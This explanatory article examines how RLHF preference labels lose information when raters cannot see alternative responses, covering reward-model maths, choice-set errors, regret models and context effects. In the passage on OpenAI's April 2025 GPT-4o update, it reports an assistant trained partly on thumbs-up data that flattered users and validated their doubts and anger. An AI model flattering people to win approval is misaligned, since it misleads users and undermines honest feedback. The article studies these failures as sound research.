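# Quality of human preference labels when raters do not know the available alternatives

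## What a preference label is and what raters do not see

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one response from an AI assistant is better than another, or their score for a single response. Developers use these labels to train assistants like ChatGPT and Claude through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the labels, called raters, include paid annotators and ordinary users. A rater usually sees one or two responses, seldom more than four, and never every response the assistant could have given. The label therefore records a choice from a small set that someone else put together, and the developer uses it to influence how the assistant responds in conversations the rater will never see.

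In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert places RLHF between two other training stages. In the first, developers give the model example answers to imitate. In the other, they train it by trial and error on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer. Developers use preference labels to train most of what no program can check, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

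### From one prompt to a trained assistant

Suppose a user writes: "I have £40,000 saved and want to open a café. Here is my plan. Is it any good?" In the plan, rent is £3,000 a month and the café is open every day, with 30 customers a day spending £6 each.

The developer first has a language model write several responses to this prompt. The responses differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Response A praises the plan as thoughtful, puts the monthly takings at £8,400, treats the rent as comfortably covered and suggests a loyalty card. Response B lists ten things any new café needs, from a hygiene inspection to a cash-flow forecast, and gives no opinion on the plan.

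A rater then reads the two side by side and picks A, because it at least deals with this particular plan. This task is a pairwise comparison. It involves joint evaluation, which means judging options side by side or in direct succession. A rater who saw only A and gave it four out of five would be doing separate evaluation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes these first two steps in its notice on model training. The model writes multiple responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

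Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. A common build, according to Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single score. The scores should predict which response raters would choose. Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook:

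$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r*(*x*, A) is the score of response A, and *P* is the chance that a rater picks A over B. If the scores are equal, *P* is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, about 88% if A scores 2 points higher, and about 95% if A scores 3 points higher.

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. It then predicts that raters pick A 38% of the time, but the rater picked A. The fitting procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, so each such label pushes A's score up and B's down. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where the predictions best match the recorded choices.

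The formula uses only the gap between scores. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted choice. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and a choice between two excellent answers can produce the same label as a choice between two terrible ones. The strength of a preference is often lost too. In *Preference Data*, the book's chapter on collection, Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's early work, where raters used an eight-point scale but the researchers reduced each rating to a binary signal before fitting the reward model.

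Finally, the developer trains the assistant using the reward model. The assistant writes new responses to the café prompt and many others, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Raters take no part in this step. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same basic process for ChatGPT, except that OpenAI combines several reward signals. If the reward model learned from the labels to score praise above neutral advice, the assistant will begin to praise business plans, and quite possibly essays and song lyrics.

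### Three things a rater may not know

The rater who picked A did not see the other responses the model could have given to the same prompt. One of them, response C, might read: "Thirty customers at £6 brings in £5,400 a month. After rent you have £2,400 for ingredients, energy and all wages, which is too little. Look for a cheaper site before you sign anything." Many raters who preferred A to B would prefer C to both. This does not by itself make the label wrong, since they may still prefer A to B. But seeing C can also change how they compare A and B. After reading C, a rater may notice that A does not test the plan, while B at least mentions a cash-flow forecast, and may choose B instead. Psychologists and economists call this a context effect, in which the other options present change how a person judges an option. A thumbs-up for A alone is equally open to this effect, because the rater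 may have been content with A only in the absence of a better response.

The rater also did not know what other designs the developer could have built. A design is a consistent way for an assistant to behave, such as being blunt or flattering, and each response is one sample of it. Lambert illustrates the difference with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt assistant tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one first acknowledges the stress and then suggests one quick run-through. Most people might choose the warm reply on one bad evening, but a single exchange gives them little basis for judging whether they would choose the warm assistant for a year of feedback on their work.

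In the café case, response A is what a flattering assistant would write about any plan. If the rater learned that the same assistant had used the same warm words for a plan with double the rent, the praise would carry no information, and the rater might well mark A down even though its text had not changed. Ten more responses to the café prompt might never reveal this pattern, because it only shows up across different prompts.

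Last, the rater may lack facts about the response in view. The figure of £8,400 in response A is wrong, but a rater who does not check the multiplication will take it as a sign of careful work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A calculator, a search engine or an expert can correct this, but none of them would reveal the missing responses or designs. A rater can verify every sentence on the screen and still give a label that she would withdraw if she saw what else was possible.

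In practice, missing facts and missing options are hard to distinguish. Response C contains the correct sum, so a rater who sees it gets both an alternative and a fact-check. If judgements change when an experiment adds a better answer, researchers have to separate these two causes before they can attribute the change to the wider choice.

### Who decides what the rater sees

The choice set is the options a person could choose from, and for paid raters the developer fixes it. According to Lambert's chapter, developers want "on-policy" data, meaning labels on responses from their current family of models, because each model has its own patterns and the reward model will have to score them later. A developer typically buys the labels from a vendor, agrees on a long document of instructions, and receives weekly batches over about six weeks. Lambert puts a small contract at around $500,000. On-policy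 data has a sound technical basis, but it narrows the choice set because two responses from one model tend to be similar in character. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him for comparison, and the two answers are very close in content.

The number of candidates shown to raters has changed over time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the first work on language models, in 2019, had people choose from four completions, and that later projects switched to pairs. Interfaces still differ. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, see two answers and may declare a tie, while image generators commonly offer several pictures at once. In a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that the number of points on the scale and the option of a tie are choices that change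 the data.

Companies seldom publish details of how they collect preference labels. NVIDIA's collection is one of the best documented, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step. The researchers drew responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, ranging from very small ones to one with 340 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of two different models' responses to the same prompt. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and justified their ratings in a sentence or two. They were allowed to search the web but not to use language models.

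Annotators could also answer that neither response was valid, which was the only option on the form for rejecting both. Wang and colleagues removed every item on which even one annotator chose it. This filter keeps out junk, but it also means that the reward model is never trained on a pair that an annotator rejected as a whole.

Other developers intervene more. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes human annotators who compare several responses from the company's best current models on a five-point scale. Existing reward models rank the responses beforehand to give the annotators "initial guidance", so the annotators start from a predicted ranking that is itself based on earlier labels. They also pick the response that needs the least editing and correct it, partly because, according to the report, the sampled responses lack diversity.

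In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how often such sets leave out particular values. They sampled responses from 21 language models to everyday prompts and used a judge based on GPT-4o to sort them along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from secular-rational to traditional values, and the other from self-expression to survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. With ordinary independent sampling, an average of only 15% of four-response sets included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented response.

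Yet some people want such responses. When the researchers gave 15,000 people in five countries a hand-made set of responses that covered these values, their choices spread widely across both dimensions. The researchers compare raters who are not offered the response they want to a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can only choose between an apple and a banana.

The automated judge agreed with hand labels in 80 to 91% of cases, so the coverage figures are approximate. By the same judge's labels, coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values when Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The models could write these responses but rarely did so unprompted. For their own collection of 233,319 comparisons, the researchers showed each rater three responses of this kind and one default response at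 the start of a conversation. The study covers broad cultural values, so coverage of bluntness or flattery would need to be measured separately.

Some developers collect no labels themselves and rely on choice sets that someone else assembled. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, uses an existing open reward model for its preference stage, with no new human annotation. The model being trained writes the responses, but their scores still depend on which candidates were compared in the reward model's training data.

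With a thumbs-up button in a chat, the user sees one reply and the conversation before it. OpenAI tells users that the entire conversation may be used for training once they press the button, and Anthropic stores the whole related conversation. The record therefore includes the context but no alternative reply. The user may have been comparing the reply with one from yesterday, with a rival assistant's or with nothing in particular, and the developer has to guess which. A wrong guess can introduce errors into the reward model even when the user answered sincerely.

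### Three standards of label quality

Judging one label better than another requires a standard, and developers have not settled on one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who supply evidence about some question, and raters who have the authority to decide it. If a rater and the developer disagree, the rater is mistaken under the first model and the developer is mistaken under the third. In their early work, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which leaves no standard for checking their labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the field must ask whether such answers are preferences before combining them.

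Experiments on labels use three tests:

- **Recovering a known quality order.** The experimenter knows which response is better, for instance because she planted an error in the other one, and counts how often raters choose correctly.
- **Stability on repetition.** The same rater judges the same item again on a later occasion, and the experimenter counts how often the answer is the same. This is test-retest agreement.
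- **Endorsement after reflection.** The label matches the rater's considered preference, the one she would still hold after learning the relevant facts and alternatives and thinking them over.

Most datasets report agreement between different raters, which is none of these. Wang and colleagues report a weighted agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but they computed it after keeping only the three most similar judgements per item and dropping items where even those were far apart. Raters can also agree because they all saw the same two candidates and all missed the same third candidate.

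A label can pass any one of the tests and fail another. The café rater might choose A over B every month for a year, then see response C, learn that the assistant praises everybody, and no longer endorse any of her twelve labels, even though they were stable. Stability is especially weak evidence when the screen stays the same, because the rater may be forming her preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes prominent. Such a constructed preference can come out the same way each time.

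Raters can also fail a test with labels they would stand by. A rater who has thought hard about blunt and warm assistants and finds them equally good may choose differently each time without regretting any of the choices. A user in distress might prefer a kind answer with a small error to a cold answer without one, and still prefer it on reflection, even though she would fail a planted-error test. Such tests are the easiest to run and score, but they only work where someone already knows the right order, so they can't be used to judge preferences about how blunt an assistant should be.

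OpenAI encountered the gap between approval and endorsement in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The model turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The company blamed a combination of changes and said that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Because OpenAI made the decision to withdraw the model, the episode does not show how many of the users who had pressed thumbs-up would have changed their rating.

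## What a label can tell a reward model when alternatives are missing

Even if every rater read carefully and answered sincerely, a reward model could learn nothing about flattery from their labels. This follows from the arithmetic of the Bradley–Terry formula. It is easiest to see in a simple reward model that describes each response by a list of features φ, such as how flattering or how specific it is. Each feature has a weight *w*, and the score is the weighted sum:

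$$r(x,y) = w_1\varphi_1(x,y) + w_2\varphi_2(x,y) + \dots + w_d\varphi_d(x,y)$$

### Features that both responses share

Imagine that the rater in the café example compares response A, which praises the plan, with a response D from the same flattering assistant. D is just as warm as A but vaguer about the plan. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores:

$$r(A) - r(D) = w_{\text{flattery}}\,[\varphi_{\text{flattery}}(A) - \varphi_{\text{flattery}}(D)] + w_{\text{specific}}\,[\varphi_{\text{specific}}(A) - \varphi_{\text{specific}}(D)]$$

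A and D flatter equally, so the first bracket is zero and the flattery weight drops out. The table shows two reward models that both give specificity a weight of 2 but give flattery opposite weights. Response C is the blunt response with the correct sum.

| Response | Flattery | Specificity | Score if flattery weighs +3 | Score if flattery weighs −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | −1.2 |
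| D | 1 | 0.4 | 3.8 | −2.2 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both reward models score A one point higher than D, so both predict that raters pick A over D 73% of the time. But C ranks last under one model and first under the other, so one would train an assistant to flatter and the other would train it to stop flattering. Having ten thousand more raters compare A and D would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not determine the flattery weight.

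Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe fitting such a model as logistic regression on feature differences. Labels can identify only the weights, or combinations of weights, that affect a difference. In a real reward model, the features are a language model's internal numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and no single one need represent flattery. The same algebra applies to any combination of features that has the same value for both responses.

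Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the result as a bound on the error in the weights. With *n* labels, *d* features and a chance of at least 1 − δ that the bound holds,

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w^* \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\varphi_i^1 - \varphi_i^0)(\varphi_i^1 - \varphi_i^0)^{\top}$$

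Here *w*\* holds the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones, and φ¹ and φ⁰ are the features of the two responses in a pair. The right-hand side shrinks as labels accumulate, but the matrix Σ measures error only in directions where the compared responses differed. If no pair differed in flattery, an error of any size in the flattery weight counts as zero. Zhu and his co-authors also construct cases in which a system that always picks the top-scoring response falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels it learns from.

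The reward model still needs a weight for flattery, and the best source is other pairs in the dataset. If raters compared a flattering comment on an essay with a neutral one, their choices help set that weight, but the developer has to assume that flattery matters as much for business plans as for essays. On-policy pairs are a poor source because the two responses tend to be similar. Responses from two different models, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, can differ more.

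A difference in flattery is also less informative if other features change with it. Liu, Shi and Sun print a pair of answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma", while the preferred one correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. A reward model can't learn from that label alone how much to reward correctness rather than length or caution. It can learn this only from further pairs that vary one of these without the others.

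If no pair settles the weight, the weight depends on how the developer trains the reward model. In the simple weighted-sum model, each training step moves the weights along a feature difference, so a weight on a feature that never differs keeps its starting value. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which pulls it towards zero. Real reward models start from a pretrained language model, and developers usually adjust the whole network, so the effective weight on flattery comes from pretraining and from side effects of other labels. Raters don't choose the weight in any of these cases. Zhu and his co-authors propose a more deliberate method, a "pessimistic" fit that marks down responses unlike those in the comparisons. They prove that it does well with enough data if the dataset covers the relevant responses. The method guards against ignorance about flattery, but developers still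 don't learn from it what raters think of flattery.

The weighted sum is a simplification. If flattery made raters more forgiving of vagueness, for instance, the same difference in specificity would matter less to raters when both responses are warm, so the choice between A and D would carry some information about flattery. But a developer could detect this only by comparing warm pairs with cool ones, which again requires responses that the rater of A and D did not see.

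### Differences that the rater misses

Response A's false figure of £8,400 is a different problem, because it distinguishes A from B but the rater may not notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice, the quantity that goes into σ, as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Δ is the gap in value that the rater would find after considering all the relevant information. The multiplier β measures how much of that gap her choice reflects, and η represents any default tendency, such as picking the first response.

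Leaving η aside, a large gap (Δ = 4) with β = 0.05 gives log-odds of 0.2, so 55% of raters choose the better response. A tiny gap (Δ = 0.2) with β = 1 also gives 55%. A standard reward model treats both pairs as close calls, although in the first case one response may be much worse than the other. More labels of the same kind do not separate the two cases, because their distribution depends only on the product βΔ. The number of labels needed just to find out which response is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²), so cutting β from 1 to 0.05 at the same gap multiplies that number by 400.

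Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose a technical answer is best, one plain answer is decent, and another plain answer is poor. Raters skim the technical answer, so they prefer it to each of the others only 52% of the time. The gap between the two plain answers is obvious, so 73% pick the decent one. With 100 labels on each pair, the technical answer wins 104 times in total and the decent one 121 times. When all pairs get equally many labels, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by total wins, so the decent answer comes first even though most raters preferred the technical one. Xing constructs a three-item case with the same reversal.

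Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero. In the actual votes, the sums differ from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention could produce this, but so could differences in who voted on which pair and what they had asked.

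### Mistakes about what a person could have chosen

A single judgement can carry more information than a pairwise comparison if the developer knows what else the person could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. A person compares two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it. If she chooses the path around the rug, the robot can rule out that she likes robots on her rug, but it can't tell whether she wants it to reach the goal, because both paths do. If she instead demonstrates a path to the goal, the robot can also learn about the goal, because she could have shown it a path that stopped short.

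Jeon and her co-authors treat both kinds of feedback as a choice from a set *C*, made by someone who is noisily rational. This means that she usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, and errs more often when options are close in value:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With two options and a β of 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. The sum in the denominator runs over everything she could have chosen, so anyone who learns from her choice has to know that set or guess it. The set is explicit in a comparison but implicit in a demonstration. Jeon et al. call implicit sets "risky" because a wrong guess can lead to worse conclusions about what she wants.

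Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot wrongly guesses which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping. She never notices the shop's cheaper packet, which has more peanuts but dull wrapping. A robot that assumes she considered both packets will conclude that people like her enjoy paying more for fewer peanuts.

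The size of the mistake is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose β is 1 and the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the flashy packet is worth 2 points more to the shopper than the plain one, or 2 points less.

- **If the robot knows that she saw one packet,** she was certain to buy the flashy one under either hypothesis. The purchase is no evidence, and the probability that she prefers flashy packets stays at 0.50.
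- **If the robot assumes that she saw both,** it calculates that she would buy the flashy packet with probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers flashy packets rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

More data makes this worse. After three such purchases the robot would be over 99% sure, although it still has no evidence at all.

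Freedman and colleagues sorted a robot's mistakes about which options a person had into five classes: A1, A2, A3, B2 and B3. The letter A means that the person could choose the best option, and B means that only the robot's imagined set included it. The number shows whether the robot left out options (1), added options (2) or did both (3). There is no B1, because a robot that only leaves options out cannot imagine one that the person lacked. If the robot wrongly assumes that a shopper could have chosen the plain packet, which the shopper would have preferred, the mistake is B2.

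The researchers then simulated people and robots in four small grid worlds with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. The simulated person showed the best path in her set, and the robot inferred how she valued lava and time. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by acting on the wrong set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Class | Robot's error about the set | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
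|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Left out options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Added options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Added options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Did both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so in most runs the mistake did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret, almost 25 in the worst case. These happened when the path the person showed was the worst one in the robot's imagined set. In one example, the person had only two bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she had also rejected shorter paths with less lava, and concluded that she preferred long paths through lava.

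Freedman and colleagues also based a fifth grid world on a more human mistake. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people tend to assume that a goal is where you stop. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. This error led to a regret of 0.666. The robot also ended up less certain than it should have been, whereas the peanut robot was too certain, so a wrong choice set can distort confidence in either direction.

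Swapping the person's set and the robot's set turns an A1 case into an A2 case with the opposite regret, and vice versa, so the regret from the two classes cancels out. Freedman and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that the expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped and the person picks the same option from either set.

Raters of AI responses are unlikely to meet either condition. They see so few of the possible responses that a developer who is wrong about which ones a rater considered will more often overestimate the number than underestimate it. The second condition excludes the case at issue, in which a rater would have chosen response C if she had seen it. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set, because this makes B3 less likely. Assuming a large set may be right for avoiding disasters,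 but it is also the mistake the peanut robot made, and in the grid worlds it still led to worse results when the best option was missing from the person's set.

The researchers acknowledge that they used toy environments and mostly drew the choice sets at random. They also tested only demonstrations. In AI training, the closest equivalent is an example answer that an annotator writes for the assistant to imitate. Imitation makes that answer more likely and every other possible answer less likely, including many the annotator never thought of. If she leaves out the sum of the café's takings because it did not occur to her, the assistant learns to leave it out too.

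Edits raise the same question. Jeon et al. describe two ways to interpret a person's correction to a robot's movement. The first treats it as a choice from every correction she could have made, which implies that she was content with everything she left alone. The second treats it as showing only that the new version is better than the old. An annotator who fixes a spelling mistake in response A has certainly shown that the corrected version is better. If the developer treats the edit as a choice from all possible edits, it also counts as approval of the £8,400 she left unchanged.

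Jeon et al. model a thumbs-up as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. The developer has to guess that expectation. A user who was used to a worse assistant may approve of response A, while one who was used to a better assistant may not, even if both value every feature in the same way. A developer who assumes they had the same expectation will wrongly attribute the difference to the users' tastes.

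Pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem because the question fixes the set of alternatives, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. When a rater picks A over B, the denominator contains only A and B. The error can still return if she read only one of the two. It also returns if the developer takes "A is better than B" to mean "A is good", a judgement that the label does not contain.

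### Judging a response against the best possible one

The noisily rational formula has people compare the options in front of them. Another possibility is that they judge each option by how far it falls short of the best that could have been done. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, developed this idea for short clips of behaviour in games and robotics. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that they prefer the clip with less regret. For tasks in which an action always has the same outcome, they define it as

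$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

*V*\* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given point. Regret is therefore the value lost through the behaviour in the clip. The chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

The two models predict opposite preferences for a pair of clips of a speeding car. In the first clip, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a near-certain crash with a scrape. The reward model of preference predicts a preference for the first clip because it shows no damage. The regret model predicts a preference for the second because its driver did the best thing possible, while the driver in the first clip did not.

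Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many preferences based on regret would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Preferences based only on the reward in each clip are not always enough. For example, a robot might have to choose between a safe option worth 0 points and a gamble with even odds of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with the better outcome ranks winning over safety over losing in both cases, so we can't tell from her preferences whether the robot should gamble.

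To test the model on people, the researchers taught participants a delivery game with roads, coins and obstacles, then showed them pairs of clips. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the game. The regret model predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward-only model and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice people made. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

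The definition uses the true best behaviour, so it assumes that people can recognise that behaviour. Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to hold less well where people lack expertise. A rater who does not know what an assistant could have written can only compare a response with the best one she can imagine, so her beliefs about alternatives can affect the label.

How much missing alternatives matter depends on the question. Suppose a rater values response A at 2 points and response B at 1, and can't imagine anything better than A. Their regrets are then 0 and 1. After she sees C, which she values at 5, the regrets become 3 and 4. The difference is still 1, so she still picks A over B with a probability of 73%. Knox and colleagues note that, in general, the regret model gives the same predictions as the ordinary one if two clips start from the same point, run to the end of the task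 and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions when nothing follows them.

When a rater scores A alone, there is no second regret to cancel the first. Once the rater learns of a better alternative, A goes from seeming flawless to seeming 3 points short of what was possible, and a thumbs-up could well become a thumbs-down. If the regret model is right, ignorance of alternatives therefore affects separate evaluation far more than pairwise comparison.

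Responses are harder to compare when the conversation will continue. A response F might ask the café owner what her ingredients cost before giving an opinion. Its value depends on what the assistant does with her answer, so a rater comparing F with A has to imagine the rest of the conversation. A rater who believes that assistants only give generic advice will see little point in the question and choose A, but might choose F if they knew that the assistant would return a full set of accounts.

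Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to partial answers, such as the first steps of a maths solution, in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by where they expect it to lead and by what else the writer could have done. Their training method, which uses regret in place of reward, improved results on mathematical benchmarks and human preference datasets. However, they base the claim about human judgement on earlier work in psychology, and a training method can improve results without accurately describing how raters think.

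### When a third option changes the choice

Seeing response C might make a rater switch their preference from A to B. Neither the regret calculation nor the Bradley–Terry formula produces such a switch between two finished answers unless C changes what the rater believes about A or B. Both rely on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding a third option does not change someone's preference between the first two.

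In the noisily rational formula, the assumption means that the ratio of the probability of choosing A to that of choosing B is exp(β[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]), which does not depend on the other options. If A beats B by 73% to 27% and a third response as good as A is added, the shares become 42% for A, 16% for B and 42% for the third response, so A is still chosen 2.7 times as often as B.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up drinks market to show how fixed scores can fail. Customers first decide whether they want a cola, and those who do nearly always choose Pepsi over Coke. When only Coke and 7-Up are on sale, each gets 50% of the market. When Pepsi is added, Pepsi gets 49%, Coke 1% and 7-Up 50%. The customers aren't confused, but no set of fixed scores fits both situations. Coke and 7-Up need equal scores to match their equal shares in the first, and equal scores would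 give them equal shares in the second.

DeepHalo is a neural network that drops the assumption. It gives each option a value that depends on its company. For response A in a set with B and C, the value is

$$u_A(\{A,B,C\}) = v_A + v_A(B) + v_A(C) + v_A(B,C)$$

The first term is A's base value. The next two are the changes that B and C each cause by being present, and the last is any further change they cause together. If all terms except the first are zero, the model reduces to the standard one. The extra terms can represent several context effects that researchers have found in human choices. A decoy, for example, is an option clearly worse than A that makes A more attractive, so its term is positive. An option very similar to A can draw choices away from it, which makes its term negative.

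DeepHalo predicted real choices better than the standard model on hotel booking and travel data. For shopping trips in the San Francisco area, its loss on new data was 1.53, against 1.73 for the standard model. It did almost as well on that dataset when Zhang, Wang and colleagues allowed only effects from single options and pairs, which suggests that a model of context need not be very complicated. They did not test it on judgements of AI responses.

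A developer could not simply fit DeepHalo to ordinary preference labels, because a comparison of A and B reveals only the combined quantity

$$[v_A + v_A(B)] - [v_B + v_B(A)]$$

If raters put A one point above B, A may be one point better in itself, or the two may be equally good and B's generic checklist may make A's attention to the plan look impressive. Labels on sets of three would show whether adding C changes the comparison between A and B. They would still not isolate the base values without further assumptions, because every observed choice takes place in some context.

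Some developers have collected rankings of more than two responses and then discarded the context. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, by splitting each ranking into all its possible pairs, as Zhu and his co-authors describe. A ranking of four responses becomes six pairs, and the reward model is trained on each pair as if the rater had not seen the other two responses. The fitted scores still converge to the right values if independence holds, but if it fails, the split removes the information that could have revealed the failure.

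Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, relax the standard model in another way. Their model keeps the weights fixed but uses only some of the features in each comparison, depending on the pair. For example, a rater might focus on length when two café responses differ greatly in length, but on tone when their lengths are similar. The developer has to supply the rule that determines which features count for each pair.

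Combining many people's choices can also produce reversals, even if no one changes their mind. In a simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), an RLHF-trained system nearly always chose the majority's favourite when there were two options, and nearly always chose the other of those two when the data included a third. Similarly, the technical answer from the earlier example ranks first if the data contain only that answer and the decent one, but second once the poor answer is added. A reversed ranking therefore doesn't show that individual raters experienced a context effect.

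According to *RLHF and IIA* (2023), the independence assumption does little harm when developers fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons in the usual way, but does more harm with other question formats and training methods. This claim is about how the training algorithms behave, so it leaves open whether raters who see only A and B would give the same answer if they also saw C.

### The size of the errors

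None of these models can determine how large the errors are in a working assistant. The 0.1 shortfall comes from a case that Zhu and his co-authors constructed to make the standard method fail, and the regret of 2.059 is in units of grid-world reward. To estimate the damage from shared features, a developer would have to measure how often the two responses in a pair are equally flattering and what raters choose when one is more flattering. To measure context effects, the developer would need the same raters to compare A and B with and without C, in a design that separates the effect of C's presence from the effect of the facts it contains. To use the regret model, the developer would also have to know what each rater believed an assistant could do, which a click on A or B does not record.

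## Which judgement counts as a considered one

If the café rater switches from the flattering response A to the checklist B after reading the blunt response C, the developer has two sincere but contradictory labels from one person on the same pair. The obvious reason to prefer the second label is that she knew more when she gave it. But she may also have switched because she was getting tired, or because C's curt tone made B seem friendlier, so the second label isn't more authoritative just because it came later.

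Philosophers have long argued about the closely related question of whether a person's good depends on what she wants now or on what she would want if she knew more.

### What a better-informed person would want

People's wants don't always match what would benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it if he tried it. The woman is wrong about the option in front of her, like a rater who believes A's takings figure. The pineapple case is closer to that of a rater who has never encountered a blunt assistant.

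Many philosophers treat informed preferences as authoritative. Sobel traces this approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Applying this test doesn't require anyone else to tell the rater what she should want. If her liking for A fades once she pictures paying the rent out of the café's real takings, it depended on her not thinking about the rent, and she has little reason to be guided by it.

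The economist John Harsanyi made a person's own preferences the final test of what is good for her, but distinguished the preferences she shows from her true ones. These are the preferences she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. He argued that respect for the person allows others to correct her facts and her logic, but not her tastes. A developer who followed this view could give the rater a calculator to check the sum, but couldn't overrule her if she still preferred the warm reply afterward.

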